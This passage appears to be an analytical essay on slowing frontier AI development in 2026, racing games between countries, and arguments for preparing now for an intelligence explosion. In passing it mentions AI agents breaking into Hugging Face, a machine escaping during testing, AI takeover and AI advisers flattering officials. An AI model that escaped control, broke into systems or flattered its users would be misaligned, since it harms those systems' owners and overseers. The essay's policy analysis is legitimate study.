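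Once a company loses its lead, continuing to pause no longer delays the most advanced AI, but it does change who controls that AI. Whether this is good depends on how careful the new leader is.

### What an industry can do

On 19 August, Siegler (2026) compared the state of AI to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had made no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Employees of leading AI companies had published an open letter about pacing the frontier that summer, and Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

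Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but not from a machine that escapes during testing.

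In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. By November he had concluded that voluntary steps were not enough, and he now wants a law that binds every company.

One of Amodei's proposals deals directly with Good's feedback loop. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. If a company has to wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, it can complete only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, or about six with a 60-day wait, even if the research itself takes no time. The rule would not limit how large each improvement is, though,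 and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt.

OpenAI's leaders responded by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the company also suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. A regulator could easily check this number, but a small improvement in predicting text might come with a large improvement in hacking.

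Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Rules that slow everyone equally tend to keep the leader in front. This is a reason for someone outside the industry to write the rules, though it does not show that the rules would be bad.

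### What governments can do

Governments could make every company in their country slow down, but President Donald Trump refused, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). The AI safety channel that he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up may help their governments deal with incidents, but it does not limit the pace of research.

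On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may affect how carefully the companies work, but it would not stop any of them from going faster.

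China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was also hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). An expert told CNA that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

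Vinge's argument suggests that each country will race no matter what the other does. Carlsmith shows that this does not follow if the danger is great enough. In his example, a country thinks that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Let us say that the country values extinction at 0, a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 60, and a shared world at 80. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for the country are then:

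| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 72 | 24 |
| Rush | 50 | 37 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. With these numbers, the country should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 37 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, and Carlsmith notes that they would be easier because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain.

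The result changes if a government thinks the danger is small. If it puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent whatever anyone does, rushing is worth 95 when its rival goes slowly and 76 when its rival rushes, while going slowly is worth 76 and 57 respectively. The government will therefore rush whatever its rival does. It would gain nothing from an agreement, because both going slowly is worth 76 to it, the same as both rushing. Two governments that disagree about the danger may therefore fail to reach an agreement even if each trusts the other to keep its word.

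## Why a near takeoff with foreseeable results would call for work now

People have delayed some earlier technologies and changed who controlled others. If they can do the same with superhuman AI, they have to decide when to start. According to the urgency argument, they should start at once:

1. A takeoff may be near.
2. People can foresee some of its results.
3. What they do beforehand can change those results.
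4. Some of the useful work is possible only beforehand.
5. The stakes are high enough to justify the cost.
6. So people should begin that work now.

The unpredictability objection is against the second premise, and the inevitability objection is against the third. People discuss the fourth premise less, but the case for starting work now depends on it. A homeowner who knows her roof will fail in ten years has a reason to replace it at some point, but no reason to buy the tiles this week unless the shop is about to run out.

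### From Singularitarians to preparedness

The first people to organize around the argument wanted the singularity to come sooner. Yudkowsky set up his mailing list in April 1999 because people had complained that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and that those talking lacked the resources to act. New members had to offer time, brains, influence or money. Because money was the scarcest of these, he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire". A few days later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, suggested that merely curious people could read a weekly summary instead, because members would share fewer ideas in front of them.

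The list was only for discussing immediate choices. Its rules excluded ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss those topics was to go back to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, also changed what the word "Singularitarian" meant. It had meant someone who believed that technology would cause a singularity, and he redefined it as someone who acts to make one more likely. As in his reply to Burkhead, he did not think that one was bound to happen. His case for haste went roughly like this:

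1. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence can have a conscience, and a superweapon cannot.
3. Nanotechnology will lead to a very short war across the whole planet, so superintelligence has to come first.
4. Delay would not change these options, and 150,000 people die every day in the meantime.
5. So humanity's best chance is to create a superintelligence as fast as possible.

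The fourth step is the weakest. Even if the options stay the same, a delay could change how well people carry them out, just as a surgeon who waits for test results performs the same operation with a better chance of success. Yudkowsky also argued that enforcing a delay would drive the research into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists.

Other people wanted preparation more than speed. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's concept, the Australian writer Damien Broderick called for hard thinking and public discussion. He warned that if people put off the analysis because the subject seemed too frightening or too silly, they would lose the chance to steer the outcome. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, turned this attitude into a research agenda in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that human-level AI could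 well arrive before 2100, that much more capable machines would probably follow, and that the result would depend on whether people had learned to control them. They recommended prioritizing research that reduces the risk over research that increases it.

The most detailed recent version of this argument is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They think even perfectly controlled machines would leave people with hard decisions and very little time to make them.

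### How soon things could change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against the first premise. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Electricity did little for productivity for about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to go through the same stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organizations slowly learn to use them, most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

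They still want governments to act, by gathering evidence and making society more resilient to many kinds of harm. They oppose drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come, such as allowing only a few companies to develop powerful AI, because these measures would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but it gives less protection against harm that happens before adoption. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without any customer first reorganizing its work around them. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research long before a hospital could use it on patients.

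MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on the growth of research. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows far faster. The table shows why this difference might suddenly matter. It assumes that human research starts at 100 units and grows by 5 percent a year, and that AI research starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold.

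| Year | Human research | AI research | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 105 | 10 | 115 | 14% |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 83% |
| 3 | 116 | 1,000 | 1,116 | 431% |

Someone watching only the total amount of research would hardly notice the machines' contribution in the first year, but by the third year they are doing nearly all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They think this would happen even if AI did not improve itself, computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly than they do now.

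The table adds the two kinds of research together, as if machines could replace people at every task. Thorstad's bottlenecks are a reason to doubt this, since a thousand times as much thinking does not make a clinical trial a thousand times shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up much more than particle physics or drug development. They also say that nobody can be sure of an intelligence explosion this century, but their case requires only a serious chance of one.

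### A century in ten years

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within a day.

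If everything had sped up equally, history would have been the same but shorter. The danger is that people would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would also lag. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it was legally required to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

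MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for a development that people could handle well or badly, with a large effect on how good the future is. Their threshold is a change of at least 0.1 percent of the difference in value between immediate extinction and a world where everyone cooperates to bring about the best outcome. Besides a takeover by AI and new weapons, their challenges include:

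- **Concentrated power.** A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. An army and a civil service of loyal machines would remove that check.
- **Locked-in values.** Human supporters change their minds or die, but a regime could store a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.
- **Digital minds.** Nobody knows which machines, if any, would be conscious. If conscious machines deserved the vote, a rule of one vote per copy would give the most power to whichever machine copied itself fastest.
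- **Space.** A country or company that claimed the resources of the solar system first could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone.

These are mostly forecasts of the questions people will have to answer, which are easier to predict than the answers. A couple expecting a baby can foresee that they will have to choose a school, even though they don't yet know which one will suit the child.

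Even so, a list like this will miss a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would not have come close to foreseeing many of its main problems. They propose spending much of the effort on things that help with almost any problem, such as AI tools that check facts and arguments, and officials who know how to use them. This is a kind of robust plan, and it depends less on the second premise. But a government must still be able to judge whether a tool is likely to help, since the same technology that checks arguments can also write misleading ones.

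### What people cannot leave to later machines

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only one problem deserves work beforehand, which is alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Their argument is simple:

1. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and nothing else we prepared will matter.
2. If it is aligned, it will solve our other problems better than we could.
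3. So we should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, a chemist who spends years searching by hand will help only the patients treated before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the process. But they argue, for several reasons, that other problems cannot wait.

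Some problems may arise before there is a superintelligence that could solve them. An ambitious politician or executive could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company. This is easier than a takeover by AI alone, because such people already have some power and want to use the AI. When superintelligence arrives, they will control it, so nobody else will be able to use it to restore the old balance of power.

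Some solutions are available only early on. It can take years to negotiate a treaty or train an expert, and better advice may not shorten the process much. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in office when a takeoff begins may still be there when it ends. Machine learning researchers can now refuse to work for a reckless company, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they organize to do so, but refusing will have little effect once machines can do their jobs.

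An agreement to share power is possible only while nobody knows who will win. Say that one country has an 80 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first and getting everything, and its rival has a 20 percent chance. Each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, because the first slice matters more than the last. The values are then:

| | Race for everything | Agree to split 80/20 |
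|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Rival | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both prefer the agreement. But once the leader has won, it can keep everything, which it values at 1, so it no longer has a selfish reason to give away a fifth. They therefore have to agree before either wins, and something has to make the winner honor the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible is very difficult, although they think AI could help.

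Early work can also affect what help people get from superintelligence and how soon they get it. Civil servants who handle sensitive information often cannot use the best AI models, and changing the rules takes time. Developers are already deciding whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge him, and those decisions may carry over to later systems.

These reasons are not equally strong. The danger that someone will seize power with moderately capable AI is the hardest to dismiss, because it does not depend on how good later machines are at solving problems. The claim that treaties would still take years is less certain, because good mediators might speed them up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope that rules made now will last, and point out that the most recent major agreement on outer space has stayed nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. But for most of that time nobody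 could have made money by mining an asteroid, and the agreement may not survive once breaking it is profitable.

### Whether to work now or in ten years

Even if some work has to come early, a person with one year to give may do more good by waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of something comparably bad and permanent, and the further away they are, the harder it is to see what would reduce them. Someone who starts early may choose the wrong risk or focus on the wrong part of the right one. They may also do work that others would have done anyway, or could do much more easily with later tools. Ord thought specific research done early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

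He also described four reasons to start early:

- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort goes to waste.
- Skills and good organization last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer.
- Early work can produce more workers. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has many stages that people can do only in order, like the floors of a skyscraper.

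He was least sure about the last of these, because he did not know how many years ahead such research would have to start. He thought work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much early as late. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

Ord wrote in July 2014, when the median expert in a recent survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and do more of the direct research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so on his schedule people would now do more direct research, even if they still accept the 2040 estimate.

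In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt also argues for paying special attention to the possibility that a risk will arrive soon. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but if it arrives late, many more people will have worked on it by then, and extra work usually helps less when others have already done a lot.

For example, suppose people will have done 1,000 years of work in total if a takeoff comes soon and 30,000 if it comes late, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to that total. The extra year is then worth 30 times as much if the takeoff comes soon. If an early takeoff has only a 10 percent chance, it contributes 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the expected value and a late one contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than three quarters of the value comes from the less likely case.

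A researcher with one year to give can combine these ideas in a small table. She can do direct research now, do it in ten years, or spend the year now training other people.

| | Takeoff within ten years | Takeoff later |
|---|---|---|
| Direct research now | 6 | 1 |
| Direct research in ten years | 0 | 4 |
| Training others now | 3 | 10 |

Direct research now is worth 6 if the takeoff is near because few other people will have done any, and only 1 if it is far off because the work will be badly aimed. If p is the probability of a takeoff within ten years, researching now is better than researching later when

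6p + 1(1 − p) > 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/3. If nearsightedness is as bad as Ord feared, so that research in ten years would be worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Someone who expects human-level AI around 2050, as the median expert does, would probably be below both thresholds. Someone who finds the *AI 2027* scenario roughly right would be above both.

Training others now is better than waiting, whatever p is, because it is worth more in both columns. It is also better than doing direct research now unless p is above 75 percent. With these numbers, people who disagree about whether the takeoff is near can agree that she should do something this year, and disagree only about what she should do. This result requires that there are people she can train who would not have learned the same things anyway.

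The best objection to the third premise is that people might be able to change the results in principle, but a very near takeoff may leave them too little time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a takeoff so soon that all three choices are worth nothing. That possibility lowers the value of each choice by the same proportion, so it does not affect which is best. She should still do direct research now rather than later if the chance of a takeoff within ten years, given that it does not come that soon, is above 1/3.

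But it does affect whether the year is worth giving at all. If the chance of a takeoff that soon were 90 percent, each choice would have only a tenth of its value, and she might reasonably prefer to spend the year with her family. News that a takeoff is closer than expected can therefore strengthen the case for work, but weaken it if the takeoff is too close. Work with immediate effects, such as improving an existing laboratory's security, would keep its value longest.

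### What the stakes can justify

People often defend the fifth premise by pointing to the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) argued that on a simple and natural model, the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming.

One simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

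V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If people removed this century's risk, the expected value would rise by v, however large r is. A high risk makes removing it seem more important, but it also means humanity probably will not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. If r is 20 percent, cutting this century's risk to 19 percent is worth 0.01 × v/0.2, or 0.05v. That equals five years of everything good in the world, which would justify a very expensive programme but not an unlimited one.

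If the danger is temporary, with a risk of 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century, the same cut is worth 0.01 × v/0.001, or 10v, which is 200 times as much. Some people expect this pattern because a well-controlled superintelligence might protect humanity from most other dangers. But the size of the stakes then depends on another forecast about the world after the singularity.

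The argument for urgency does not depend on such large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a grand challenge can matter to someone who cares only about the next few decades, and most people would pay a lot to avoid dying during that time.

Thorstad notes that belief in the singularity helped to shift charitable giving away from causes such as global health. A donor who moves $1 million from bednets to AI research gives up fairly well-measured benefits to reduce a risk by an amount nobody has measured. Even if preventing extinction is worth far more than preventing malaria, she needs some reason to think that her money will help prevent extinction. The fifth premise is therefore easier to accept for funding the world's first few hundred researchers than for every additional million dollars.

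### Urgency built on a wrong forecast

Yudkowsky's own history is a good test of the argument. In 1998 he argued that the singularity would be good, and by 1999 he was recruiting people to speed it up. In the *Principles*, which he revised in 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to us. He now expects a superintelligence built with current techniques to kill everyone.

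He changed his forecast of what a superintelligence would do, and this reversed his advice, even though his views on the stakes and on whether people could affect the outcome stayed the same. The second premise therefore has to be right about which actions would make a takeoff go better, as well as about how large its effects would be. If people are wrong about which actions would help, the other four premises only lead them to do the wrong thing sooner and with more money.

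Doubt about a forecast lowers the expected benefit of a plan based on it. Suppose that a plan raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if its forecast is right and lowers it by 10 if the forecast is wrong. If the planners are 95 percent likely to be right, the plan raises the chance by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points on average. If they are 60 percent likely to be right, the average gain is 2 points, and below 50 percent the plan does harm on average. A plan that adds 4 points if the forecast is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong also gains 2 points on average at 60 percent, and it is much safer if the planners have overestimated their judgement.

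Yudkowsky opposed banning nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a war, partly because he could not claim to know better than the people developing it. He did not apply the same doubt to hurrying superintelligence. The rules of his mailing list did not help, because they required members to take questions about whether a future was desirable to another forum. He called such questions legitimate, and people did discuss them on the Extropians list, but the members of his own list who were ready to act were not supposed to ask there whether they should.

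His mistake probably did little direct harm, because he had neither the money nor the methods to build a superintelligence. AI companies now have far more of both, and people still make some of the arguments for speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly want more time, and suggest testing requirements that would slow the fastest period of change. But they also suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could make it more gradual. If researchers find more improvements to algorithms now, machines will have fewer left to find later, and progress at its peak will be slower. This argument is reasonable if the supply of improvements is limited and the extra years go to preparation. If either assumption is wrong, the takeoff will come sooner without being any slower.
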